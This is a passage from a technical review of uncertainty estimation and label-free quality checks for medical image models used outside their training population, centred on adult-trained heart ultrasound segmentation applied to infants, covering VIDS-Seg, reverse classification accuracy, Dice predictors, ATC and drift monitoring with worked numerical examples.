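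Bayesian averaging can make predictions worse. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to them never affect the training predictions and keep their prior distribution. If a new image has bright corners, the network multiplies them by weights drawn at random from that prior. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as a cause of poor results on altered images. A Bayesian network was more accurate than an ordinarily trained one on normal photographs, but on heavily pixelated photographs it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

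In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding ordinary scores when training sets had 5,000 images or fewer. A standard Bayesian network may therefore be less confident about infants, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

### A prior that depends on the patient

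VIDS (Variational Inference under Distribution Shifts) replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on the training images and the new patient's image. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, define it through an energy function, which adds up the log-probabilities of every possible answer for every patient. With two classes, let pᵢ be the probability that a set of weights gives to disease in training patient i, and p* the probability for the new patient. The energy is

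E(θ) = Σᵢ [log pᵢ + log(1 − pᵢ)] + log p* + log(1 − p*),

and the prior is proportional to exp(E). The new patient therefore multiplies the prior by p*(1 − p*). This factor is 0.25 when p* is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.9, and 0.0099 when it is 0.99, so weights that give an extreme answer for the new patient become less plausible. The same holds for the training patients, but their labels also enter the posterior and pull the predictions towards the right answers. The new patient has no label to do so.

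Zhou and Levine also let new images influence the weights, but in the opposite direction. They assume that each image has a clear answer, so they favour weights that give confident predictions. They then average several adapted networks to preserve some uncertainty. If adult-trained networks all misclassify infants' images in the same way, this method could make the wrong predictions more confident.

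Slavutsky and Blei illustrate VIDS with a logistic model that has two features. The raw score is β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and x₂ is 0.5 for every training patient. Since β₂ always adds β₂/2 to the score, the training data can determine β₀ + β₂/2 but not β₀ and β₂ separately. (The paper gives the sum as β₀ + β₂, which would be right if the constant were 1.)

Suppose the data determine that β₁ = 1 and β₀ + β₂/2 = 1, but leave three combinations of β₀ and β₂ equally plausible. The table shows each combination's predictions for a training patient and a new patient, both with x₁ = 1.

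| β₀ | β₂ | Training patient (x₂ = 0.5) | New patient (x₂ = 3) | p*(1 − p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.0009 |
| −1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 |

A standard Bayesian model weights the three rows equally and gives the new patient a probability of 0.96. VIDS weights them by the last column, which reduces the probability to 0.88. For a patient with x₂ = 0.6, close to the training data, both methods give 0.90.

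Fischer and Özkan Elsen say the range of plausible weights widens when a patient is unfamiliar. In this example it narrows, because 99% of the probability now falls on the first row. Slavutsky and Blei's appendix also describes the prior as concentrating. Confidence falls because the remaining weights give a less extreme prediction, not because their predictions vary more. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many sets of weights can represent the same function, so uncertainty about the weights is different from uncertainty about the predictions.

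The adaptive prior also has little effect where the adult data already clearly determine the answer. In the heart rate model, weights that left the prediction for the newborn undecided would gain a factor of about 100 from p*(1 − p*), but they would lose a factor of about 150 if they made the right answer 0.05% less probable for each of 10,000 adults. VIDS can therefore correct overconfidence about questions that the training data leave open, but it can't be expected to correct a rule that is firmly established in adults and wrong in infants, such as the cut-off for an enlarged heart. Slavutsky and Blei designed it for covariate shift, where the relation between image and answer stays the same.

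### Imitating unfamiliar patients with adult data

Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for a realistic network, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network to approximate it. This inference network receives the new patient's embedding and a summary of the training embeddings, such as their average. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each weight in the model's last layer. Training maximizes

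(average log-probability of the training labels) − (divergence from the adaptive prior),

where the divergence measures how much the approximate distribution differs from the prior. The software then draws several sets of weights for each patient and averages their predictions.

The inference network must learn to handle unfamiliar patients, but the developers have only the original training data. They draw many small samples from it at random, with replacement, and treat each as if it came from a different clinic. If 5% of adults have unusually small hearts, a sample of 20 contains one such adult on average, but about one sample in 13 contains three or more. Training penalizes variance between samples to keep the network from doing well on some and badly on others.

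Slavutsky and Blei prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the new clinic's patients. The proof sorts patients into categories and assumes that every category in the new clinic also occurs in the training data, or that the exceptions are few. If the training data contains only adults, the guarantee doesn't cover a clinic for infants whose images fall outside the adult range. The proof also requires an impractical number of samples. For five categories and a total error of at most 0.2 in their shares, it requires hundreds of millions of samples of 40 patients. Fewer may work in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

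The original tests of VIDS are only indirectly relevant to infants. In one simulation, Slavutsky and Blei removed all training cases in the middle of a variable's range, where the two classes overlap. VIDS was correctly most uncertain in this gap, and its calibration error was 0.011, compared with 0.018 for the best of three distance-based methods. However, infants are more likely to lie beyond the edge of the adult data than in a gap within it. A second simulation tested values beyond the training range, and VIDS had the lowest prediction error there too.

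On real data, Slavutsky and Blei reported only the accuracy of the predictions, not the quality of the uncertainty estimates. They also kept some of the shifted group in the training data. In the photograph tests, that group made up 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images. The equivalent for a heart model would be a training dataset that was 10% infants.

### VIDS-Seg and the heart

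In August 2026, Fischer and Özkan Elsen adapted VIDS to segmentation as VIDS-Seg. It uses a U-Net, a common segmentation network that typically has 10 to 100 million weights. An inference network can't practically output a distribution for each weight, so VIDS-Seg makes only the last layer random. With 64 features and two raw scores per pixel, this layer would have 2 × 64 + 2 = 130 weights.

Fischer and Özkan Elsen first train the U-Net on adults in the usual way. They then freeze everything except the last layer and train the inference network. For a new image, VIDS-Seg works as follows:

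1. The frozen U-Net computes the features at every pixel.
2. The inference network compares these features with a summary of the training images, which contains the mean and standard deviation of each feature. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each weight in the last layer.
3. The software draws 20 sets of weights and calculates a probability map with each.
4. It averages the 20 maps, draws the outline where the average crosses 0.5, and calculates the entropy at each pixel.

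The entropy map is the uncertainty estimate. As with an ensemble, high entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the 20 maps disagree.

Freezing the U-Net limits what the method can detect. If the features of an infant's heart closely resemble those of an adult's, the inference network receives nearly the same input and has no basis for a different output. Distance scores have the same overlap problem.

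### Accuracy by age

Fischer and Özkan Elsen trained VIDS-Seg on EchoNet-Dynamic, a public collection of more than 10,000 adult heart ultrasound recordings from Stanford. They tested it on children's recordings from EchoNet-Pediatric. The children's recordings come from Stanford's children's hospital and exclude congenital heart disease, according to *Marrying Perona Malik diffusion with Mamba*, which also uses them. Both collections come from Stanford, so differences between institutions probably matter less than in most comparisons of adults and children.

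Experts had traced the ventricle in two frames of each recording, one when it was full and one after it contracted. Fischer and Özkan Elsen filled in the tracings to make reference outlines. They then recalculated the ejection fraction from these outlines and excluded patients whose result differed from the recorded value by more than five percentage points.

VIDS-Seg had an average Dice score similar to those of an ensemble of ten U-Nets and PHiSeg, a model that generates a range of plausible outlines to represent ambiguity in expert labels. The table gives the approximate averages.

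| Age | Outlines | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 304 | 0.84–0.85 |
| 1–2 | 442 | above 0.90 |
| 3–5 | 702 | above 0.90 |
| 6–12 | 1,982 | above 0.90 |
| 13–18 | 2,366 | above 0.90 |
| All | 5,796 | – |

The infants' outlines also varied more in quality, and their edges were farther from the reference edges. Fischer and Özkan Elsen give no scores for adults, but *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Echocardiography for Systolic Function Assessment* reports a Dice score above 0.9 for the model originally developed on EchoNet-Dynamic. Outlines for children over one therefore seem to be about as accurate as those for adults. The drop within the children's collection is confined to infants, which is strong evidence of an age effect. It occurs with all three methods, so VIDS-Seg doesn't make the outlines more accurate, and its value depends on the uncertainty estimates.

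### Where the errors are, but not which patients to check

Fischer and Özkan Elsen mainly measured the correlation, within each image, between the entropy map and a map of the errors. The error at a pixel is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A correlation of 1 means uncertainty and error rise and fall together across the image. They also repeated the test after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on held-out adults.

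| Method | Infants | Older children | Infants, scaled | Older children, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS-Seg | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| PHiSeg | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

VIDS-Seg located errors better than the ensemble, and the difference was statistically significant in both age groups, before and after temperature scaling. But part of this advantage is easy to obtain with temperature scaling, which raised the ensemble's correlation in infants by 0.15, more than the initial gap of 0.13 between the ensemble and VIDS-Seg.

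A clinician reviewing an image could use such a map to decide which part of the outline to correct. A hospital deciding which images to open needs a different measure, because the correlation ignores the overall level of uncertainty. If the errors at three pixels are 0, 0.2 and 1.0, entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 have a correlation of exactly 1 with them, and so do entropies of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. An infant's image could therefore have a tenth of the entropy of an adult's image with the same errors, and still have a correlation of 1.

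The figures also don't show that VIDS-Seg responds to unfamiliar patients. Its correlation is only slightly higher in infants than in older children, and the difference is larger for the ensemble, which has no mechanism for recognizing unfamiliar patients. VIDS-Seg's advantage at every age suggests that it locates doubtful edges better in general.

Fischer and Özkan Elsen could answer this question with the outputs they already have. They could reduce each entropy map to one number, such as the average in and around the predicted ventricle, and compare its distribution in held-out adults and in each age band. They could then calculate an AUROC for how well this number separates outlines with a Dice score below, say, 0.8 from the rest. They should also calculate the AUROC among infants alone, because a number that was merely higher for infants could do well on the full set without separating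 good infant outlines from poor ones.

*Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zepf, Wanna and colleagues, 2023) reports part of such a test on a standard Bayesian segmentation network. The study gave each image a single uncertainty score, then compared the scores of familiar images with those of unfamiliar ones, such as smartphone photographs of skin and MRI scans with added artefacts. The average score was higher on most of the unfamiliar sets, even though the network's posterior didn't depend on the new image. For brain scans, dropout recognized unfamiliar images better. The study didn't test whether the score finds bad outlines.

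Zepf and colleagues' network also suggests a comparison that is missing for VIDS-Seg. VIDS-Seg differs from the ensemble and PHiSeg in several ways, so its better results may come from the random last layer instead of the adaptive prior. Fischer and Özkan Elsen reduced the influence of that prior by giving the divergence term a weight of only 0.1. A fair test would compare VIDS-Seg with the same frozen U-Net and a random last layer of the kind Kristiadi and colleagues proposed, whose distribution is the same for every patient. *L-FUSION* (2025) already uses a similar design for fetal ultrasound.

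An even easier check would be to run VIDS-Seg on an infant's image but give the inference network an average adult's features in step 2. If the entropy map barely changed, the method would not be adapting to the patient in any useful way.

### Ejection fraction in infants

The three methods estimated ejection fraction about equally well in children over one. In infants, VIDS-Seg had the smallest average error and the least variation. Fischer and Özkan Elsen also measured how well each method's estimates identified infants whose ejection fraction was below 50%. The AUROC was 0.94 for VIDS-Seg, 0.90 for the ensemble and 0.81 for PHiSeg.

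This is the study's best sign that VIDS-Seg particularly benefits infants, but it concerns accuracy rather than warnings, because the researchers calculated the AUROC from the estimated ejection fractions without using the entropy maps.

VIDS-Seg's outlines give better ejection fractions despite similar Dice scores, possibly because its errors are more consistent. For example, if a ventricle holds 10 millilitres when full and 4 after contracting, and both outlines cut off a quarter of the volume, the measured volumes become 7.5 and 3, and the ejection fraction is still 60%. The study doesn't test this explanation.

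The AUROCs are also imprecise. The 304 outlines come from about 152 recordings, at two outlines per recording. *Marrying Perona Malik diffusion with Mamba* reports that 86% of the recordings in the collection have an ejection fraction of at least 55%. If the infants are typical of the collection, at most about 20 of their recordings fall below 50%. With 20 abnormal and 130 normal recordings, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the difference between VIDS-Seg and the ensemble. The collection also averages more than two recordings per child, so there may be fewer infants than recordings.

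Comparing the methods on the same infants would reduce the uncertainty, but Fischer and Özkan Elsen report neither a confidence interval nor a significance test for the AUROCs. A useful follow-up would include more infants with weak hearts and count each child once. It would also test whether high entropy predicts a large error in the ejection fraction, for example more than ten percentage points.

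### From the entropy map to a threshold

Fischer and Özkan Elsen propose alerting a clinician when entropy exceeds a threshold, but they did not test any threshold. They acknowledge that the signal "may not yet suffice as a standalone alert signal" without further calibration. They suggest adding conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from labelled cases, but note that its guarantees don't hold for patients unlike those cases.

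They also identified infants as the group at risk by comparing the outlines with expert tracings in each age band, not by using VIDS-Seg's uncertainty. A hospital without expert tracings for its infants couldn't make that comparison.

For a realistic test, researchers would choose the threshold on adults alone, for example so that it flags 5% of their outlines. They would then apply it unchanged to the children and report, for each age band, how many bad outlines it catches and how many good ones it flags. They should compare it with the simplest alternative, flagging every patient under one year old. That rule would flag 304 of the 5,796 outlines, or 5.2%, without access to the model. VIDS-Seg would be worth the extra work only if it avoided flagging infants whose outlines are good, or caught bad outlines in older children.

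### What "no retraining" requires

Fischer and Özkan Elsen describe VIDS-Seg as a safety layer for any deployed segmentation model that needs no retraining or additional labelled data. Its main practical attraction is that it works without any images of children. But someone still has to train the inference network, which in the study took 30 passes over the labelled adult data, using 40 random samples of 32 images. VIDS-Seg also requires access to the U-Net's internal features.

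A hospital that developed its own model has all of this. Only the vendor could add VIDS-Seg to a closed product. The researchers could show that the method suits deployed products by using only a few hundred labelled adult images from the hospital to apply it to a network that someone else trained.

VIDS-Seg also replaces the model's last layer, so it can change the outlines. Keeping the original outlines and using only the entropy map would avoid this, but the map would then describe the uncertainty of a slightly different model. The method that Kristiadi and colleagues studied also needs the network's weights and training data, but it estimates the spread of the weights after training and keeps their average values. In the two-class case, with the approximation given above, a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so the outline doesn't move.

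### One task and one pair of datasets

All the evidence for VIDS-Seg comes from one structure, one ultrasound view and one pair of collections. Fischer and Özkan Elsen don't report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with a different random starting point.

Heart ultrasound models can also be retrained for children. In *Video-Based Deep Learning for Automated Assessment of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction*, Reddy, Lopez and colleagues (2023) introduced the children's collection and a model for children, which they report matches human experts. The VIDS-Seg experiment is therefore best understood as simulating a hospital that lacks such data. Adding a model trained on children to the experiment would show how much accuracy that hospital loses by relying on warnings instead of retraining.

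Recordings from a second hospital would show whether the results hold outside Stanford. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Model for Pediatric Echocardiography Analysis* describes a test on such recordings, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, though experts might first have to trace the ventricles. For a different task, researchers could use the public set of 359 children's CT scans described earlier. An adult model's errors on those scans vary greatly by organ and age, so they would be a harder test of whether uncertainty rises with error than a collection where a model does badly only on infants.

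## Estimating the quality of an output without a reference answer

A hospital can also use software to estimate the Dice score of a model's finished outline from the image and the outline, without an expert's tracing. Many methods for doing this don't need the model's probabilities or internal features, so they work with a closed product.

### Reverse classification accuracy

Reverse classification accuracy (RCA) assumes that an outline is correct and then tests how well it serves as an example for outlining other images. Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, introduced the method, which for a heart model works as follows:

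1. The model outlines the ventricle in a new patient's image.
2. Software treats this outline as the right answer and builds a second, much simpler segmentation program from that one image.
3. The second program outlines the ventricle in a set of reference images that experts have already outlined.
4. Software calculates the Dice score for each reference image and takes the highest as its estimate of the original outline's quality.

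If five reference images give scores of 0.41, 0.66, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.59, the estimate is the highest score, 0.88, because a program built from one image works only on images that resemble it. A bad outline should produce low scores on all five reference images.

The best second program was simple image alignment, which stretches the new image until it matches a reference image and carries the outline along. Valindria and colleagues tested it on 15 structures in whole-body MRI scans of 35 healthy volunteers. The estimated Dice score was off by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, compared with more than 0.2 when the second program was a neural network trained only on the new image.

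The method failed on the bladder, where it rated some bad outlines as good. Valindria and colleagues suggest that even a poor outline contained enough of the bladder's unusually bright pixels for the second program to find the bladder in at least one reference image.

Robinson, Valindria and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation*, applied RCA to heart MRI scans from UK Biobank, a study of middle-aged and older adults. They used 100 reference scans and called an outline poor if its Dice score was below 0.7. On 4,805 scans, RCA sorted 95% of the outlines correctly. But most of the outlines were good, and RCA caught only 443 of the 589 poor ones (75%), with 77 false alarms. When they instead defined a poor outline as one whose edge was on average more than 2 millimetres from the expert's, RCA caught 2,429 of 2,497 (97%).

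These outlines came from software that the researchers had deliberately weakened to produce a range of quality. The researchers also tested RCA on 900 outlines from a strong neural network, all of them good, and RCA rated 898 as good. This shows that RCA rarely raises false alarms on whole hearts, but it doesn't show that RCA catches a strong network's failures, because the test included none.

RCA did much worse on the muscle wall of the left ventricle in the same 900 scans. It underestimated the Dice score by about 0.27 and sorted only 5% of the outlines correctly. Thin structures are probably hard because small alignment errors lower their Dice score more. A one-pixel sideways shift gives a Dice score of 0.95 for a strip 20 pixels wide, but 0.75 for a strip 4 pixels wide.

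### Faster versions

Robinson and colleagues' method took 11 minutes per scan, too long for a clinic to repeat a bad scan while the patient is still there. *ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) replaced the alignment step with UniverSeg or SAM 2, large networks that can outline a structure from one example without further training. These took 0.37 and 0.70 seconds per image, compared with about a minute for alignment on the same computer. The new method also picks the reference images most similar to the new image, so it needed only eight.

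Cosarinsky and colleagues ran tests on ten segmentation tasks, including segmenting livers, lungs, skin lesions and cells. The table shows how closely the estimated quality correlates with the true Dice score for three structures, and gives the same correlation for two of the uncertainty methods described earlier.

| Structure | RCA with SAM 2 | Altered copies | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
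| Liver on CT | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Lungs on X-ray | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Heart on X-ray | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The correlations would probably be lower in a clinic. The researchers saved networks partway through training to get outlines of widely varying quality, and it is easier to tell a terrible outline from a good one than to rank outlines that are all fairly good.

Cosarinsky and colleagues also gave each estimate a range that should contain the true Dice score 90% of the time. With SAM 2, the range contained it 82% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. In a separate experiment on liver scans, the range contained the true score 54% of the time when they used 200 labelled images to set its width, and 78% with 1,000. In the main results, the rate for the same dataset was 90.5% with 273 images, and they don't explain the difference. They warn that the ranges become less reliable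 when the patient population changes, so ranges set on adults aren't guaranteed to contain the true score 90% of the time for infants.

### Adult reference cases and infant hearts

RCA assumes that the reference images are representative of the new patients. If an infant's heart doesn't align with any adult reference, RCA will give both good and bad outlines a low score, which shows little more than that the patient is an infant, a fact already known from the date of birth. Robinson and colleagues argue that the assumption is a minor problem, because a model would do badly on very different patients anyway and RCA would give its outlines low scores. But an adult-trained model can outline many infants' hearts well.

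If the alignment does work, perhaps because an infant's ventricle differs from an adult's mainly in size, RCA could catch large errors, but it would still miss many that matter. The three-month-old's outline described at the start missed a quarter of the full ventricle. If that outline is too small by the same proportion in every direction, its Dice score is still about 0.90, far above a cut-off of 0.7. RCA's estimates are usually off by 0.05 or more, so it couldn't reliably distinguish this outline from a very good one.

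Using infants as reference cases would solve the first problem but not the second. If eight similar images are enough, a hospital would need far fewer infant cases than it would to retrain a model. The children's heart recordings used to test VIDS-Seg already include expert tracings of infants. Robinson and colleagues tested only adults, and Cosarinsky and colleagues report results by dataset instead of age, so neither study shows how much infant references would help.

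### Networks that predict the Dice score

Another approach is to train a second network to predict the Dice score directly. *Pseudo-Label Foreground Quality Weighting for Domain-Generalized Fundus Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a simple version for photographs of the retina. Developers run a segmentation model on images that experts have outlined and calculate the true Dice score of each output. They then train the second network to minimize the average of

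|predicted Dice − true Dice|,

added up over the two structures in each image.

This network receives the outline but not the photograph, so it can learn that a ragged or broken shape usually means a low score, but it can't check whether a smooth shape matches the anatomy. A similar network for hearts could give a high score to a neat outline that cuts off part of an infant's ventricle. Other versions also receive the image, which should help if the training images include infants.

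The training data must also include bad outlines. *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs* (Marcianò, Chaptoukaev and colleagues, 2025) notes that examples covering every level of quality are hard to collect. A network trained only on a model's mistakes on adults may not recognize the model's mistakes on infants.

In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026), AI agents trained their own Dice predictors and used them to revise outlines. The predictors ranked outlines from different patients well, with a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.88, but the correlation fell to 0.25 for outlines of the same image. The predictors barely helped the agents, whose failure rate was 16.8% with them and 18.2% without. When the agents had access to the true Dice score, their failure rate was 1.1%.

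A clinic mainly needs to rank outlines from different patients, and the predictors did this well. But the low correlation within a single image suggests that they may partly learn which images are difficult instead of which outlines are wrong. What they learn about difficulty in adults might not carry over to infants.

nnQC, a method by Marcianò and colleagues, generates a substitute for the expert's outline. One network learns the range of shapes that experts draw. A second network generates a new outline within that range, guided by the image, the slice's position in the scan and the outline being checked. Software then compares the two outlines, using the Dice score or any other measure. In tests on seven organs and 15 public datasets, nnQC estimated quality better than earlier methods, even when the outline being checked was badly damaged or missing.

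If nnQC was trained only on expert outlines from adults, it may generate an adult-shaped ventricle for an infant and give a good outline a low score. It may also make the same mistake as the model it is checking and give a bad outline a high score. A hospital could retrain nnQC on infants without access to that model's weights, but it would need expert outlines of infants.

### Checks of shape and physiology

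Simple rules can catch some errors without training. The table shows several of them applied to the three-month-old, whose outlines gave volumes of 7.5 millilitres before the heart contracted and 4 millilitres after.

| Rule | Does it suit infants? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ventricle is one connected region with no holes | Yes | Pass |
| The ventricle is smaller after it contracts | Yes | Pass |
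| The ejection fraction is between 0% and 100% | Yes | Pass (47%) |
| The full volume is normal for an adult | No | Flag, as for every infant |
| The full volume is normal for the child's size | Yes, with norms for infants | Probably pass |

The first three rules follow from basic anatomy and physics, so they hold at nearly any age. They catch gross errors, such as an outline in two pieces, but miss a plausible outline that is too small. Adult norms flag every infant, even when the outline is right. Infant norms avoid those false alarms but would probably also miss the undersized outline, because 7.5 millilitres could be normal for a slightly smaller baby.

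Rules also have to suit the disease. Requiring the outlined region to be connected makes no sense for the COVID-19 lung damage that González and colleagues studied, which appears in scattered patches. In a child with congenital heart disease, a correct outline may break a rule written for normal hearts.

### Estimating accuracy for a whole group

A hospital with many unlabelled patients can estimate what fraction of them a model diagnoses correctly. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, which is accurate only if the model is well calibrated for those patients.

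*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a model's error rate on patients whose diagnoses are unknown. ATC uses patients with known diagnoses to set a threshold on the model's confidence, chosen so that the share of these patients below it equals the model's error rate on them. The share of new patients below the same threshold is the estimated error rate for them.

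Suppose a model is right about eight of ten adults, and the hospital then runs it on ten infants whose diagnoses are unknown.

| Patients | Confidence scores |
|---|---|
| Adults | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.72, 0.60 |
| Infants | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58 |

The model is wrong about two adults, so the threshold is set at 0.75, which leaves two adults below it. Four of the ten infants are also below 0.75, so the estimated accuracy for infants is 60%. Using the infants' average confidence as the estimate gives 80%. A third method, difference of confidences, starts from the adults' accuracy of 80% and subtracts the 7-point drop in average confidence between adults (0.87) and infants (0.80), which gives 73%.

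In Garg and colleagues' tests, mostly on everyday photographs, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But ATC depends on confidence falling when accuracy does. The small heart rate model described earlier labels a healthy newborn's rate of 160 "too fast" with almost full confidence. If a hospital ran it on ten such newborns, its confidence would be above the threshold for all ten, and ATC would estimate an accuracy of 100% when the true accuracy is zero. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, attribute the problem to softmax confidence being unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

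### Why every estimate rests on an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that there is no general way to estimate a model's accuracy on new patients without reference answers. Even perfect knowledge of the labelled patients and of the new patients' images is not enough to calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new patients. The calculation also requires assumptions that determine P(Y|X), how often each answer is right for a given image. A method that estimates accuracy correctly under one kind of shift must therefore be wrong under some other kind.

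Suppose a model reports an enlarged heart whenever the heart is more than half as wide as the chest. Of 1,000 adults, 200 have the disease. The model flags 180 of them, along with 80 of the 800 healthy adults, so it is right about 180 + 720 = 900 adults, or 90%. In a new group of 1,000 patients with unknown diagnoses, it flags 500.

| Possible explanation | Patients with the disease | Model's accuracy |
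|---|---|---|
| Each ratio carries the same risk as in the adults (covariate shift) | 360 | 83% |
| The disease looks the same but is more common (prevalence shift) | 500 | 90% |
| The patients are healthy infants with naturally wide hearts | 0 | 50% |

The images, model outputs and confidence scores could be identical in all three rows, so no calculation based on them can determine which row is true. Garg and colleagues' example contrasts the first two rows. Under covariate shift, a hospital can estimate accuracy by giving more weight to labelled adults who resemble the new patients, if there are any. The third row breaks both assumptions. A cardiologist would recognize it immediately from the patients' ages, which the estimate doesn't use.

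### Tests on medical images

*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto et al., 2025) tested these methods on three large collections of chest X-rays. Models were trained to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, and each model's performance was then estimated on the collection it was trained on and on the other two. The estimated accuracy was off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on the training collection and about 5 points on the others. With an error of 5 points, the methods can still reveal a model that fails on half of all infants, provided the error isn't larger for infants than for other patients.

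Flühmann and colleagues also extended ATC to sensitivity and other measures by using separate thresholds for positive and negative outputs. This version was the most accurate overall on the unfamiliar collections.

The researchers then created a subgroup on which the model failed. They added white bars to X-rays so that the bars coincided with disease in 80% of the training images, and the model learned to use them as a shortcut. As they raised the share of test patients for whom the shortcut was misleading, the model's accuracy fell. The estimates also fell, but remained too high for this subgroup. When the researchers instead changed the share of patients with the disease from 38% to values between 5% and 95%, every method performed poorly. Infants often differ from adults in disease prevalence as well as in anatomy, so both kinds of error could occur together. The study doesn't report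 results by age.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of error. Models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so the paper's tool, MOVAL, corrects the confidence for each class separately. It also works for segmentation, where a model outlines regions of an image. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, MOVAL reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for segmentation, compared with earlier methods. The paper mainly covers changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, not changes in patients.

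The effect of a change in patients may be harder to predict than that of a change in scanners. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) used artificially altered images to predict how much a chest X-ray model's performance would change in a new setting. Overall, the predictions correlated well with the real changes (0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best older method). But demographic shifts had smaller and more variable effects than new scanners did, which made those effects harder to predict. To imitate infants this way, the image-altering software would presumably have to learn from images of infants.

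Estimates without labels can also help a hospital choose between models. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray foundation models for use at a new hospital. The best rank correlation with their true performance was 0.943, which for six models means that only one adjacent pair was swapped. However, a correct ranking doesn't show that the top model is good enough, as Inácio and colleagues' results on children illustrate.

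### Comparing subgroups

A hospital can also use RCA to compare groups of patients, by averaging the estimated Dice scores within each group. Gaggion, Echeveste and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised bias discovery in medical image segmentation*, tested this with men and women, using 911 chest X-rays. They took 12 versions of a network from different stages of training and used one version to outline the men's X-rays and one to outline the women's, in all 144 possible combinations, so that the differences in quality were known.

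Reverse classification accuracy (RCA) correctly identified which sex had the better outlines in 90% of the combinations for lungs and 92% for hearts. Excluding combinations where the Dice scores differed by less than 0.02 raised these figures to 100% and 96%. RCA's estimates of the size of the difference were less reliable and would need correcting with labelled cases.

The same comparison between infants and adults could mislead. If the reference images show only adults, infants' images may get lower quality estimates because they align poorly with the references, even if their outlines are just as good. The hospital would then find a gap that might not exist. To avoid this, it would need reference images from both groups.

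### Drift monitoring

Drift monitoring checks whether a model's inputs or outputs change over time. For example, software can track the average brightness of the images or the share of patients the model flags, and raise an alarm when the figure moves outside its usual range. This needs no reference diagnoses, but it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) argues that detecting drift is a poor substitute for measuring its effect on performance.

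Like a routine audit, drift monitoring can miss a small group. Suppose a model flags 10% of adults and 50% of infants, and a hospital images 990 adults and 10 infants a month. The hospital would expect about 104 flags a month, compared with 100 if the model flagged infants at the adult rate. That difference is hard to detect because chance alone typically moves the count by about nine. If the hospital counted infants separately, it would expect five flags instead of one, and at the adult rate, five or more would occur in only about 0.2% of months.

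Even a separate count of diagnoses in infants triggers no alarm if the hospital compares it only with earlier counts for infants, because a model that has been wrong about half of them since it was installed will show no change. The hospital has to compare the infants' results with those of adults or with the known frequency of the disease in infants. A high count could still reflect real illness, such as a winter outbreak of lung infections, so someone has to check some of the diagnoses.

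### A failing group, but not the affected child

Group estimates can be more precise than individual ones because random errors cancel out. If RCA's estimates are off by about 0.05 in either direction at random, the average for 100 infants is off by about 0.005. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that goes the same way in every infant, such as one caused by adult reference images.

An accurate group estimate also doesn't show which outputs are wrong. Suppose ATC correctly estimates that a model is wrong about 40 of 100 infants, because 40 of them have confidence scores below the threshold. The estimate would still be correct if 15 of those 40 outputs were right and 15 outputs above the threshold were wrong. A clinician who reviewed only the 40 low-confidence outputs would then correct 25 errors and miss 15 silent failures. To find those, the hospital would have to use another signal or review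 the outputs for all 100 infants.

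## From a signal to an alert and a human review

To act on a confidence score, a distance or a quality estimate, a hospital has to reduce it to one number per patient, choose the cut-off at which that number triggers an alert, and decide who reviews the flagged case.

### From a pixel map to one number

A clinic could have a specialist review only the doubtful pixels in an outline. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) warns that this produces fragmented maps that may be impractical to check. *Better than Average* (2026) points out that rejecting part of an image saves little work because a specialist must still open the image. Deferring whole images is simpler, but it discards the good parts of an outline with the bad.

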